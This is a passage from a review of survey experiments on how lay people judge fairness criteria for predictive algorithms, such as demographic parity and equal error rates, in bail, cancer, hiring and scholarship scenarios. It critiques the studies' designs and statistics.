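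A separate survey tested a third hypothesis, that people care more about accuracy when the stakes are high. It offered three algorithms: one was right 94 percent of the time (89 percent for women and 99 percent for men), another 91 percent (90 and 92), and the last 86 percent for both sexes. Participants leaned more towards the most accurate algorithm when the prediction concerned skin cancer or prison time than when it concerned flu symptoms or bail. However, the algorithm that was equally accurate for both sexes was less accurate for women than the most accurate one, so participants could have rejected it out of concern for women. The survey described the algorithms only by their accuracy, so it did not test support for demographic parity.

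### Counting predictions without checking outcomes

Of the four original candidates, demographic parity is the only one that a participant can check without looking at the true labels. A participant who ignores who reoffended and only compares how many people each algorithm flags in each group will match demographic parity very closely, even if she doesn't endorse it. In the example, she would name Tool Y because it flags two people in A and none in B.

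Ignoring the labels is very tempting, because checking false negative rates across race and gender combined can mean comparing up to eight fractions, while predictions can be compared at a glance. Comparing predictions probably also got easier with practice, because the ten people had the same mix of race and gender in every test.

The cancer result makes this explanation more plausible. Participants read in the instructions that people with a certain skin tone may be more likely to develop skin cancer. If so, an accurate algorithm would diagnose different shares of each group, and an algorithm that diagnosed equal shares would have to miss some patients or wrongly diagnose some healthy people. It's hard to believe that nearly three-quarters of participants wanted this. They would have given much the same answers if they had looked only at the predictions, and the display encouraged this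 in the same way in both scenarios. The researchers had expected different criteria to fit best for crime and for medicine, and a habit of counting predictions would explain why the same one fit best for both.

The requirement that both algorithms be equally accurate also kept participants from facing the main objection to demographic parity. If group A has three reoffenders and group B has one, a perfect predictor flags three people in A and one in B, which violates demographic parity. A supporter of demographic parity must call this predictor more discriminatory than Tool X, which flags two people in each group but misses a reoffender and flags someone who does not reoffend. No participant saw such a pair, but one still asked "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" in the feedback.

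To discourage participants from answering without thinking, Srivastava and colleagues admitted only workers whose previous employers had approved 99 percent of their work, let each take part once, and asked for an explanation of every choice. They also simulated people who answered at random, and found that demographic parity was not especially likely to be the best match for their answers. Random answering is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result. The simulation doesn't address participants who ignored the labels, however, because they would follow a consistent rule that produces the same answers as demographic parity.

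The written explanations are mixed evidence of whether participants considered the true labels. A typical one from the demographic parity category was "It expected only black females to reoffend." It mentions only predictions and doesn't say that the shares should be equal. The researchers describe another participant in this category as addressing the predictions without considering the true labels. They count this as consistent with demographic parity, but it is equally consistent with the participant not having looked at the labels. A few participants did use the labels without prompting, so the display was readable for those who tried. One wrote that "Algorithm 1 made more correct decisions for white people", and another noticed that the algorithm had cleared two white men who did reoffend.

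The version with menus is the best evidence against the explanation that participants ignored the labels. Participants no longer had to count anything, yet 17 of 20 in the crime scenario still made choices that fitted demographic parity. Effort alone can't easily explain that result, although participants could still have chosen an algorithm by looking at the predictions and then found a statistic to justify the choice. In the cancer scenario, where demographic parity is harder to defend, the number fell to 9 of 20 once the other rates were on the screen. Neither figure is precise with groups of 20. Together they suggest that some participants may have cared about flagging defendants equally, while many of the matches in the cancer scenario came from the way people read the display.

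People consider outcomes when a question draws their attention to them. Yaghini and colleagues found that participants gave reoffending a large weight when judging who deserved leniency. This task was easier than the one in the earlier experiment, because the two defendants on each screen differed in at most two respects. It also concerned desert instead of discrimination. But two of the three researchers had worked on the earlier experiment, and both studies recruited from the same online platform, so it seems unlikely that most of the earlier participants thought outcomes irrelevant to fair treatment.

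Researchers could test the explanation by hiding the true labels from half of the participants. If both halves gave the same answers, the labels had played no part in them. They could also drop the rule about equal accuracy and include perfect predictors, or ask participants at the end whether an algorithm should flag equal shares of two groups that reoffend at different rates.

### How later research used the result

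Srivastava and colleagues published the server logs of every participant's session, but no one appears to have replicated or reanalyzed their experiment. Later studies on related questions changed too much to count as replications. *The FairCeptron* (2021) offers software that generates scenarios, collects people's judgments of how fair the scenarios are, and compares those judgments with formal measures. Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, studied whether perceptions of fairness agree with measures designed for rankings. The 85 participants in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* also judged cancer predictions by race, but they saw accuracy percentages instead of individual patients. Harrison and colleagues displayed group rates for a bail model and got a contrary result.

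Other researchers have nevertheless treated the finding as evidence of people's preferences. The systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes the experiment as showing that people favoured algorithms that aim to equalise the positive rate across groups, which treats conforming to a criterion as endorsing it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) used demographic parity as its only measure of the fairness of people's AI-assisted decisions. One reason it gives is that laypeople find this criterion easier to understand than the alternatives and that it better captures their perception of fairness.

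Those two advantages may not be independent. If people's judgments match demographic parity because it is the easiest criterion to see in a display, the match results from its simplicity and is not a separate reason to adopt it. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), which tested how well laypeople understand such rules, started with demographic parity because it seemed the simplest.

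### Choosing one drink for two guests

Researchers can infer a general objective from people's choices about particular cases if the experiment is designed well. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked online workers to imagine managing a hotel and choosing one drink to serve to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. The researchers considered four objectives a manager might have: making the happiest guest as happy as possible (maximax), maximising total enjoyment (maxsum), making the less happy guest as happy as possible (maximin), or keeping the guests' enjoyment as equal as possible (inequality aversion).

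In one of the tables, each objective recommends a different drink.

| | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less happy guest | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Happier guest | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Objective that favours it | Inequality aversion | Maximin | Maxsum | Maximax |

Each participant made 20 such choices. Four of the tables separated all the objectives in this way. In another four, every drink gave the same total enjoyment, so a preference for higher totals could not influence the choice. In four more, the less happy guest got the same enjoyment from every drink, so a preference for maximin could not influence the choice. Gates and colleagues generated the remaining eight at random.

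They then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each objective. Their response model, like Srivastava and colleagues', uses the softmax function. The probability of choosing drink k is

e^(θ · F(k)) / Σ e^(θ · F(j)),

where F(k) lists the drink's scores on the four objectives, θ lists the participant's weights, and the sum runs over all four drinks. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1, so a participant can have a mixture of objectives.

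Maximin had the largest weight for 83 percent of the 36 participants in the basic version. It also came first when a robot served the drinks and when the guests were friends or strangers. When participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which, maximin had the largest weight for only 48 percent, and some participants treated the choice as a gamble on getting a drink they loved.

This inference is stronger than the one about algorithms because of the experiment's design. All the objectives depend on the same eight numbers and require only simple arithmetic. A participant who ignored part of the table would not look like a supporter of maximin, because finding the less happy guest for every drink requires reading both rows. In the experiment on algorithms, a participant who ignored the true labels would look like a supporter of demographic parity.

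Gates and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could predict new choices. They estimated average weights from half the participants and half the tables, then predicted the other participants' choices from the remaining tables. In the basic version, the predictions were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Srivastava and colleagues report no comparable test, so it isn't clear how many of their participants' individual answers demographic parity could have predicted.

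Even so, the drinks experiment shows only which of four objectives best fits participants' choices. Some of the objectives often favor the same drink, since a drink that is good for the less happy guest often leaves the two guests about equally happy. The participants never heard the objectives explained, so their choices could fit maximin without their endorsing it. Maximin also doesn't address groups or mistaken predictions. The experiment shows that people's choices can reveal a consistent way of balancing two people's interests, which is simpler than balancing error rates.

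Two further experiments looked at objectives that apply to a whole series of decisions. Participants chose two or three drinks for the same guests, and could make up for one guest's disappointment with a better drink later. Their choices fitted maximin better when the researchers added up each guest's enjoyment over the series than when they analysed each drink separately, which suggests that people kept a rough running total. But the estimated weights predicted the combinations poorly. For three drinks, they were right 11 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

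Gates and colleagues then gave new participants a single choice between six options that already showed each guest's total. The predictions were right 72 percent of the time for totals across two drinks and 60 percent for totals across three, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Having fewer options may explain part of the improvement, and the researchers also attribute the earlier difficulty to participants having to work out the totals themselves. Someone judging ten defendants has a harder version of this problem, because she must work out a group's error rate from individual cases before she can object to it.

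## Experiments on group rates

Harrison and colleagues showed each group's rates on bar graphs, so participants didn't have to count cases themselves. They told 502 American online workers that a city was considering two models for deciding which defendants should get bail. Defendants could go home if the model predicted they would appear for trial, and would stay in jail if it predicted they would not. One model treated white and African-American defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another, and the other model did the opposite. The researchers chose the two respects at random from four.

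| Property | What participants read | Unequal version | Equal version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | How often the model's predictions are correct | 79% and 53% | 61% for both |
| Outcomes | Probability of being granted bail | 65% and 41% | 53% for both |
| False positives | "Mistakenly denied bail" | 45% and 24% | 35% for both |
| Use of race | Whether the model knows the defendant's race | It does | It does not |

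Equal outcomes here means demographic parity. Harrison and colleagues took the unequal outcomes, unequal false positive rates and equal accuracy from ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, and chose hypothetical values for the other rates. The four properties give six pairings. Each pairing had one version in which white defendants had the worse figures and one in which Black defendants did, making twelve versions with about 42 people each. The number is given once as roughly 20, but the paper's percentages only fit groups of about 40. Seventy-seven percent of participants had no experience with machine learning, though more than half got every question right on a short test of quantitative reasoning.

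### Equal false positive rates against the alternatives

Participants showed a statistically significant preference in three of the twelve versions, each time for equal false positive rates. The percentages combine people who "probably" and "definitely" preferred a model.

| Alternative | Group with the worse figures | Preferred equal false positive rates | Preferred the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
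| Equal accuracy | White | 53.7% | 14.6% |
| Equal accuracy | Black | 56.8% | 18.2% |
| Equal outcomes | White | 47.4% | 15.8% |

The rest, between 25 and 37 percent, were undecided. Two of the three results had p-values of 0.044, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. In each of the other nine versions, at least 24.4 percent of participants favoured each side, and at least 8.9 percent "definitely" favoured it. A city that followed the majority would therefore leave many people unhappy whichever model it chose.

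The preference over equal outcomes disappeared when Black defendants had the worse figures. However, a direct comparison of the two versions found no significant difference, so the result does not show that people care about false positives only when white defendants suffer them. Across the whole experiment, only ten participants mentioned the disadvantaged group when explaining their choice of model.

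A preference for the model with the smaller visible gap can't explain the results. A participant who chose that way would have rejected the model with equal false positive rates, which had a gap of 26 points in accuracy or 24 points in outcomes, while its rival had a gap of 21 points in false positives. Participants also couldn't have reached their answer by ignoring what defendants would really do, as participants judging small sets of decisions may have done, because whether a defendant was "mistakenly denied" depends on that. The result also conflicts with the strong support for demographic parity in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment.

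### Equality or higher accuracy?

The preference for equal false positive rates over equal accuracy has another explanation, because a participant who only wanted fewer mistakes, and didn't care about equality, would have made the same choice. The model with equal false positive rates was right 79 percent of the time for one group and 53 percent for the other, an average of 66 percent, while the model with equal accuracy was right 61 percent of the time for both. Their false positive rates were nearly the same, at 35 percent for both groups in the first model and an average of 34.5 percent in the second.

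The questionnaire didn't give the size of each group, so participants couldn't calculate the true overall accuracy. But the less accurately predicted group would have to make up 69 percent of all defendants for the 66 percent to fall to 61. Most people who made a rough comparison would have seen an advantage for the model with equal false positive rates.

The other pairings suggest that this advantage in average accuracy probably wasn't enough on its own to move most participants. When the second property was outcomes, the model with unequal accuracy had the same higher average and also granted bail to equal shares of each group. When the second property was the use of race, that model again had the higher average and also ignored race. Participants showed no significant preference in either case. However, with about 40 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate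 effect.

The comparison with equal outcomes is better controlled. Both models average about 35 percent for false positives and 53 percent for bail, so neither has a visible advantage except in what it equalises. Participants preferred equal false positive rates in this comparison only when white defendants had the worse figures. The evidence that people favour equal false positive rates as such is therefore weaker than the comparison with equal accuracy suggests. Setting the equal accuracy at 66 percent instead of 61 would have removed the problem in that comparison.

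### The mistakes that participants didn't see

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake: jailing people who would have appeared for trial, and releasing people who then fail to appear. Participants in the comparison with accuracy saw only the first kind separately. If p is the share of a group that would miss trial, then

1 − accuracy = (1 − p) × FPR + p × FNR,

where FNR is the share of people who would miss trial but get released. With a false positive rate of 35 percent, the group with 79 percent accuracy must have an FNR of 0.35 − 0.14/p. Since p can't exceed 1, that is at most 21 percent. For the group with 53 percent accuracy, the FNR is 0.35 + 0.12/p, or at least 47 percent. The two groups therefore differ by at least 26 points, whatever their base rates.

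If half of the defendants in each group would miss trial, Harrison and colleagues' figures imply the following, with the group they call disadvantaged listed first.

| Rate | Model with equal accuracy | Model with equal false positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (shown) | 61% / 61% | 53% / 79% |
| False positive rate (shown) | 45% / 24% | 35% / 35% |
| False negative rate (not shown) | 33% / 54% | 59% / 7% |
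| Share granted bail (not shown) | 44% / 65% | 62% / 36% |
| PPV (not shown) | 60% / 66% | 54% / 73% |

The model that most people preferred has a larger gap on every other criterion. It also reverses which group does better. The model is less accurate for the "disadvantaged" group because it wrongly releases more of its members, which many of those defendants would welcome. A participant who saw the whole table might still choose equal false positive rates because they think jailing someone needlessly is the worst mistake a court can make. Another might be surprised that the model releases 59 percent of one group's no-shows and 7 percent of the other's.

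The labels could also be misunderstood. The questionnaire described the false positive figure as the percentage of defendants "mistakenly denied bail", without saying that it covers only the defendants who would have appeared in court. Anyone who took it as a share of all defendants would have seen impossible figures, because a model that is right about 79 percent of a group cannot mistakenly deny bail to 35 percent of it.

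### Unbiased, fair and acceptable

Before comparing the two models, participants rated each one separately for bias and fairness. Ratings leaned significantly towards "not biased" for sixteen of the 24 models across the twelve versions, and towards "biased" for one. They leaned significantly towards "fair" for only one model and towards "not fair" for six. One participant said that a model that mistakenly denied bail to 35 percent of each race wasn't biased, but that 35 percent "still seems like a high error rate". For this participant, equal error rates were enough to make a model unbiased, but its fairness also depended on how many people it harmed, which a group criterion doesn't measure.

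Harrison and colleagues found that 39 percent of participants rated at least one model as neither biased nor fair, but the answer scale inflates this figure. Its options were "not at all", "somewhat", "mostly" and "completely", with "don't know" in the middle, so the researchers counted "somewhat biased" as leaning towards unbiased and "somewhat fair" as leaning towards unfair. The 39 percent therefore includes people who gave both answers, who had a mixed opinion of the model and didn't necessarily distinguish bias from fairness.

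Participants significantly favoured only one model as fair. It did not use race and granted bail to more Black defendants than white ones. Of those who saw this version, 80.6 percent called it mostly or completely fair, compared with 51.2 percent of those who saw the version that granted bail to more white defendants. But only 44.4 percent of the first group would have used either of the two models they saw in place of a human judge.

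Participants generally preferred a judge to a model. The preference was significant in eight of the twelve versions, where between 58.3 and 80.5 percent favoured a judge, and no version produced a significant preference for a model. Among those who compared equal false positive rates with equal accuracy, 80.5 percent wanted a judge when the models' figures were worse for white defendants, and 65.9 percent did when they were worse for Black defendants. Most explanations for this preference mentioned a judge's ability to consider each case individually. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem shows that judges face the same conflict between the criteria, but the questionnaire gave no error rates for judges, so participants knew only the models' faults. Harrison and colleagues conclude that offering people only a choice between models is unlikely to reveal what they truly prefer.

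### Unequal rates under one rule

People may need to know what produced unequal rates before they can say whether the rates are unfair. Suppose a court flags everyone with more than a 50 percent risk of reoffending. Group C has 50 people with a risk of 60 percent and 50 with a risk of 40 percent. Group D has 50 people with a risk of 90 percent and 50 with a risk of 10 percent. Half of each group will reoffend, and the court flags half of each group. In C, 20 of the 50 people who won't reoffend are flagged and 20 of the 50 who will are not, so both error rates are 40 percent. In D, both are 10 percent. The court applied the same rule to everyone, but it can tell who will reoffend more easily in D.

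Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A rule treats people differently only at the margin, where a slightly higher or lower risk would change the decision, but error rates also depend on people far from it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that we should therefore expect an accurate tool to have different error rates whenever the distribution of risk differs between groups. The distributions differ when base rates differ, but they can also differ when base rates are equal, as C and D show.

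To equalise the error rates, the court would need better information about C or have to use less of what it knows about D. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that such adjustments often flag some low-risk people in one group and clear some dangerous people in the other, which can hurt both groups. They usually prefer to estimate everyone's risk as accurately as possible and apply a single cut-off, but they allow exceptions, such as when a bank's lending affects the long-run distribution of wealth.

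A single cut-off can also hide discrimination. In one of Corbett-Davies and Goel's examples, a bank judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their incomes and credit histories. The scores may be calibrated for each race, yet the bank turns down creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky areas. Careless developers can do the same by accident if they leave out important predictors. Group C might be hard to predict because its members' lives are unsettled, or because nobody bothered to collect the right data. The error rates are the same either way, but C has a much stronger complaint in the second case.

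### When cancer is harder to detect in one group

For *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues tested whether people's judgments take such explanations into account. Their 85 participants read about a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Most questions gave the accuracy of a model trained only on Race A and of another trained only on Race B, and many also said how much training data there was for each race. In one example the separate models were right 88 and 78 percent of the time. Participants then rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair):

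- one that was right 88 percent of the time for both races, matching the better of the separate models;
- one that was right 83 percent of the time for both, the average of the two;
- one that kept the difference, at 88 and 78 percent.

Every participant rated all 28 combinations of seven accuracy conditions and four data conditions. The accuracies of the separate models were either not stated or given as 90 percent for both, 70 percent for both, 95 and 85 percent, 75 and 65 percent, 85 and 95 percent, or 65 and 75 percent. The amount of data was either not stated or given as equal, three times as much for Race A, or twenty times as much for Race A.

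When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated both of the equal systems above the unequal one. With no information about the separate models, they gave the highest ratings to the system that was equal at the higher level. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating in all four patterns. Its ratings were significantly higher than those of the system that was equal at the average. The evidence that participants rated it above the system that was equal at the higher level was weaker, with p-values below 0.1 in three of the four patterns.

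The last comparison is odd because moving from 88 and 78 percent to 88 percent for both would help patients of Race B without harming those of Race A, yet participants didn't rate the improvement as fairer. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants took the separate models as a reference point and judged the final system by how far it departed from those models. Participants may also have doubted that 88 percent for both was achievable, although it was presented as a fact in the question.

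The amount of data affected participants' ratings in the way infra-marginality would suggest. When Race A had more data and higher accuracy, the extra data could explain its lead, and participants had no significant preference among the three systems. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, a shortage of data couldn't explain its worse results, and in three of four comparisons participants rated the system that kept the difference significantly higher than one without it. Participants seem to have accepted a disparity more readily when the task itself looked harder for one group.

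Tong and colleagues recruited unusually well-informed participants through a university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories, and LinkedIn groups for data scientists. Of the 85 participants, 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning at 5 or more out of 7, and only six rated it below 4. People without such a background may not know that more training data usually improves accuracy, in which case the same figures would mean less to them. The researchers removed 109 of the 194 people who finished the survey, for reasons such as answering too quickly or inconsistently, so the results describe people with stable opinions about the questions. The paper dates from March 2026, but the survey ran from November 2023 to January 2024.

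Tong and colleagues used tests designed for independent samples although the same people rated every system, so their p-values are only a rough guide. Accuracy was the only rate participants saw. Tong and colleagues report a preference for "equal outcomes", by which they mean accuracy parity, not demographic parity. Participants never learned whether the mistakes were missed cancers or false alarms, so the results provide little evidence about equal error rates, even though the researchers name these among the criteria that their findings call into question.

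### Showing who deserved the benefit

In hiring, too, people's ratings depend on whether a criterion is based on more than group membership. For *Human perceptions of fairness*, Sengewald, Schlichter and colleagues (2023) surveyed 258 people about an algorithm that invites applicants to job interviews. They examined demographic parity, equal opportunity (inviting equal shares of the suitable candidates in each group) and equalised odds. Participants considered demographic parity less fair than a criterion that accounted for whether the people invited were eligible. Sengewald adds in his doctoral dissertation, *Machine learning* (2026), that the researchers used four vignettes and chose interviews as a low-stakes setting.

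This agrees with Harrison and colleagues' result more closely than the names of the criteria suggest. A false positive in their bail experiment was a defendant wrongly refused release. The equivalent error in hiring is a false negative, a suitable candidate who isn't invited. Both equal opportunity and equalised odds require these wrongful rejections to be equally common in each group. The two studies may therefore have found the same concern for deserving people who lose out, expressed as false positive rate parity in one and equal opportunity in the other.

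Alkhathlan and colleagues also showed participants each candidate's qualifications. Their 480 participants rated rankings of eight students for scholarships, which ranged from $8,000 for first place to $1,000 for last. The screen listed every student's grade and group, the proposed ranking, and the total amount each group would receive. Participants therefore judged each set of outcomes as a whole, with each group's total already calculated for them. The twelve conditions, with 40 people each, varied the group sizes, how widely the grades differed, and whether the groups were Black and white or "purple" and "yellow".

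The researchers built the rankings around two versions of demographic parity for ranked lists. The first, NDKL, checks whether each group has its proportional share of the top place, the top two places, the top three and so on, with more weight on the highest places. The second, ARP, compares every pair of students from different groups and checks whether each group's students rank higher equally often. On both measures, 0 is the best score and 1 the worst.

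Participants mostly wanted students ranked by their grades. One ranking of two groups of four put every member of one group above every member of the other and scored 1 on both measures. Participants still tended to consider it fair because it followed the grades. In written comments, some participants asked for more information about students' circumstances before anyone changed the order, and others objected to changing it at all.

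Alkhathlan and colleagues also report that NDKL captured people's views better than ARP in 59 of 64 comparisons when the groups were the same size, and in 40 of 64 when the group with the higher grades had six members and the other group had two. But the rankings that did well on NDKL were closer to the order of the grades. With equal groups, the rankings that did well on NDKL reversed the grade order for three and six pairs of students, compared with seven and eight pairs for those that did well on ARP. With six students against two, one of the two rankings representing NDKL was exactly the order of the grades. People who only wanted to reward grades would therefore have appeared to support NDKL, much as people who counted predictions could appear to support demographic parity.

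Participants' ratings depended on the students' race as well as their grades. When the grades varied widely, 92 percent of participants rated the grade-based ranking positively if the six higher-scoring students were Black, but only 70 percent did if they were white.

### What a choice between rates can identify

Unlike judgments of small sets, judgments of group rates can show which of two fairness criteria matters more to a person. In Harrison and colleagues' experiment, every participant knew which equality each model offered and which it gave up. Choosing equal false positive rates over equal outcomes is therefore direct evidence that the person cares more about false positive rates, at least for gaps of the size shown. Someone who accepts a 24-point gap in outcomes to avoid a 21-point gap in false positive rates might choose differently if the gap in outcomes were 40 points and the gap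 in false positive rates were 5.

However, each participant compared only one pair of properties, so the experiment can't show which of the four anyone liked best. It also didn't offer predictive parity, the criterion on which Northpointe based its defence. A person who chose equal false positive rates over equal accuracy may have preferred to either a model whose predictions of missed trials were equally reliable for each race.

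Rates also conceal how a system treats individuals. In a hypothetical example from *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), police search "blue" drivers if their probability of carrying contraband is at least 25 percent, but "red" drivers only if it is at least 30 percent, so they are harsher towards blue drivers. But because innocent and guilty drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that succeed both suggest discrimination against red drivers. As with Hardt and colleagues' lender, exactly the same rates can also come from a different cause, in this case officers who really are harsher towards red drivers. A survey participant who saw only the rates could not tell the two cases apart.

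## Studies that ask people to choose a criterion

With direct elicitation, nobody has to infer a criterion from a pattern of answers, so the result doesn't depend on an assumption about how supporters of each criterion judge ten defendants on a screen. It depends instead on what respondents understood and what they could choose from. (Jung and colleagues avoided this method because they assumed that people often cannot say what they think fairness is.)

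Suppose a court wants to know whether people favour predictive parity or equal error rates for the tool in the example with 100 defendants in each group. A researcher has to describe both rules well enough for a respondent to check whether a tool follows them, explain what the tool is for and whom its mistakes harm, and decide which other rules to offer. She should also show the downsides of each rule, such as the 20 extra people in B whom the tool with equal error rates wrongly flags. The main studies of this kind have mostly left these downsides out.

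### Four criteria for job coaching

In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) asked 109 people at a Zurich laboratory to choose among four criteria. All had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and their average age was 23. They imagined running an employment agency that offers coaching to unemployed people if a model predicts that they will find a job afterwards. In this scenario, nobody finds a job without coaching. Two tables showed how often the model was right and wrong about white and Black job seekers, and participants answered control questions about the two kinds of error.

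Of the participants, 54 then chose from neutral descriptions of the criteria, labelled "Criterion 1" to "Criterion 4". The other 55 got there by answering two questions:

1. **Who benefits?** Participants could say that everyone who gets coaching benefits, that only those who get coaching and find a job do, or that everyone the model classifies correctly does.
2. **Whose benefits should the agency compare?** They could compare all job seekers in each group, or only those able to find a job after coaching. The researchers offered cost as a reason for the second option, since coaching anyone else might waste money.

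If participants chose to compare all job seekers, their first answer determined whether the criterion was demographic parity, the "true positives comparison" or accuracy parity. The true positives comparison requires the share of all job seekers who get coaching and find work to be the same in each group. If participants chose to compare only people able to find a job, all three first answers led to false negative rate parity, which the paper calls equality of opportunity.

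| Criterion | White / Black rate | Chosen without guidance | Chosen with guidance | Expected with guidance if people answer at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy parity | 77% / 72% | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Demographic parity | 88% / 67% | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| False negative rate parity | 78% / 69% | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| True positives comparison | 69% / 46% | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The published rates can't all be right. The figures of 78 and 69 percent match the shares of coached people who found a job, which predictive parity compares. The other rows imply that about 95 percent of the white job seekers who could find work got coaching, and about 87 percent of the Black ones. The gap is similar either way, but specialists have again confused two denominators, the number of people coached and the number who could find work.

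After choosing, participants calculated the relevant rate for each group and couldn't continue until their answers were correct. They then rated the fairness of the agency's decisions from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.2 among those who had chosen accuracy parity, 3.4 for false negative rate parity, 3.0 for demographic parity and 2.5 for the true positives comparison. Guidance did not significantly affect the ratings.

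Kandul and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap affected the ratings but the criterion did not. In their regression, ratings were about 0.6 points lower when the gap was ten points wider. But each criterion came with only one gap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the criterion. People who thought well of the agency from the start may also have been more likely to choose accuracy parity. Repeating the experiment with models that have their largest gaps on different criteria would help settle the question.

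### Does guidance uncover a view or create one?

Kandul and colleagues think the guidance helped people make better-informed choices. They emphasise the rise in support for the true positives comparison, which fits their view of who benefits. They report a z-score of 3.28 for this increase, but the counts give about 1.7, which is not significant at the usual threshold. Support for two other criteria changed more, with accuracy parity losing about two-thirds of its supporters and false negative rate parity nearly doubling its share.

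The layout of the questions could have produced both changes. Three of the six possible pairs of answers lead to false negative rate parity, so people who answered at random would choose it half the time. The guided choices did not differ significantly from what random answering would produce. The researchers point out that people with firm views who happened to be evenly divided could also produce this pattern.

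The guidance might help people notice what accuracy parity assumes. As a comparison of benefits, accuracy parity makes sense only if job seekers gain from being correctly refused coaching. Participants without the guidance had the same facts, yet more of them chose accuracy parity than any other criterion, and any who had missed this assumption might be glad to have it pointed out. But when the first question asked whether correct refusals were a benefit, 15 of the 55 guided participants said they were, so the guidance did not simply correct an oversight.

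Guided participants also chose between only two criteria in the end. Someone who said that the only people who benefit are those who find a job could not choose demographic parity. The researchers could have shown everyone all four criteria afterwards and asked whether they wanted to switch. They could also have varied how many pairs of answers led to each criterion. If this changed which criterion was most popular, the questions would be creating the preference. Kandul and colleagues call perceptions of fairness malleable and warn that someone could use guidance to manipulate people.

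### One questionnaire in four countries

For *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. Respondents considered how to fairly hire salespeople, give awards to employees, and award a school art prize when some pupils' artist parents may have helped them. The groups were men and women in the first two scenarios, and children of artists and other children in the third.

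The questionnaire offered four rules under everyday names. "Equal Number" selects the same number of people from each group, regardless of group size. "Equal Ratio" is demographic parity, "Equal Probability for Qualified Candidates" is false negative rate parity, and "Equal Probability for Qualified/Unqualified Candidates" is equalised odds. Respondents rated their agreement with each rule, then chose one or said they would adopt a different rule.

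French respondents most often chose equal numbers, while those in Japan and the United States most often chose false negative rate parity. Equalised odds had the highest share in China, although the most popular choice there varied with the scenario. Choices differed more by country than by gender or religion. The agreement ratings were much less informative because respondents tended to accept most of the rules in every scenario. In France, the ratings hardly differed between rules, even though people favoured equal numbers when they had to choose.

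Between 30 and 40 percent of respondents in each country made the same choice in all three scenarios. If people picked at random from the five options, 4 percent would do so. The choices were therefore not purely random, although someone who ticked the same box each time without reading would also look consistent.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the French result may reflect policies for balanced representation at work. They also mention that equal numbers is the easiest rule to understand, and that it came first in the list. The comprehension test makes these last two explanations hard to dismiss. The researchers analysed only the responses of people who got at least four of eight questions right, which left 512 people in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 241 in France. Each question had four options, so about 11 percent of people who guessed would pass. If everyone who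 didn't understand the rules guessed, roughly 97 of the 241 French respondents would have passed by luck.

The test had two questions on each rule, so people could also pass by understanding only equal numbers and demographic parity. They would then be choosing among four rules without understanding two of them. The English questionnaire also wrongly explains demographic parity, which it calls "Equal Ratio", with the text for "Equal Number", although the worked example next to it is correct.

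### Do people understand what they choose?

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha and colleagues explained one fairness rule to each respondent in everyday language, then asked nine questions to test comprehension. One question was whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. In the first survey, 147 people learned about demographic parity and got an average of 6.2 questions right. Seven of the nine questions had two possible answers, so someone who guessed would have got about four right.

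The second survey randomly assigned 349 people to demographic parity, false positive rate parity, false negative rate parity or equalised odds, all applied to hiring. After the researchers dropped questions that didn't fit well with the rest, the average score was 53 percent. People with a university degree scored 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. Scores were 11 points lower for false negative rate parity than for demographic parity, though this comparison is only approximate because the first score came from four questions and the second from seven. The researchers had described false negative rate parity in terms of qualified applicants who don't get offers, and several respondents asked why an employer would turn down qualified people.

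People who understood a rule better tended to approve of it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The second survey found the same tendency, but it was very weak (a correlation of −0.11). People may need to understand a rule before they can see its drawbacks. Support for a criterion may come disproportionately from people who don't know what it requires.

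Asking people whether they understood is not a reliable check. In Saha and colleagues' first survey, more confident people scored higher, but in the second, confidence was unrelated to scores. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports only a weak correlation (0.26) between confidence and scores among 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers who used a program for assessing a job-matching algorithm. People already familiar with fairness metrics felt they understood the program better but did not score significantly higher on the test. The median score after using the program was 43 percent, although most of the marks were for questions about a combined fairness score, not the definitions of the criteria. Of the 70 participants, 42 still correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice, and test scores did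 not predict who would do so. The program displayed the worst-scoring groups, so people could find them without knowing what the scores meant.

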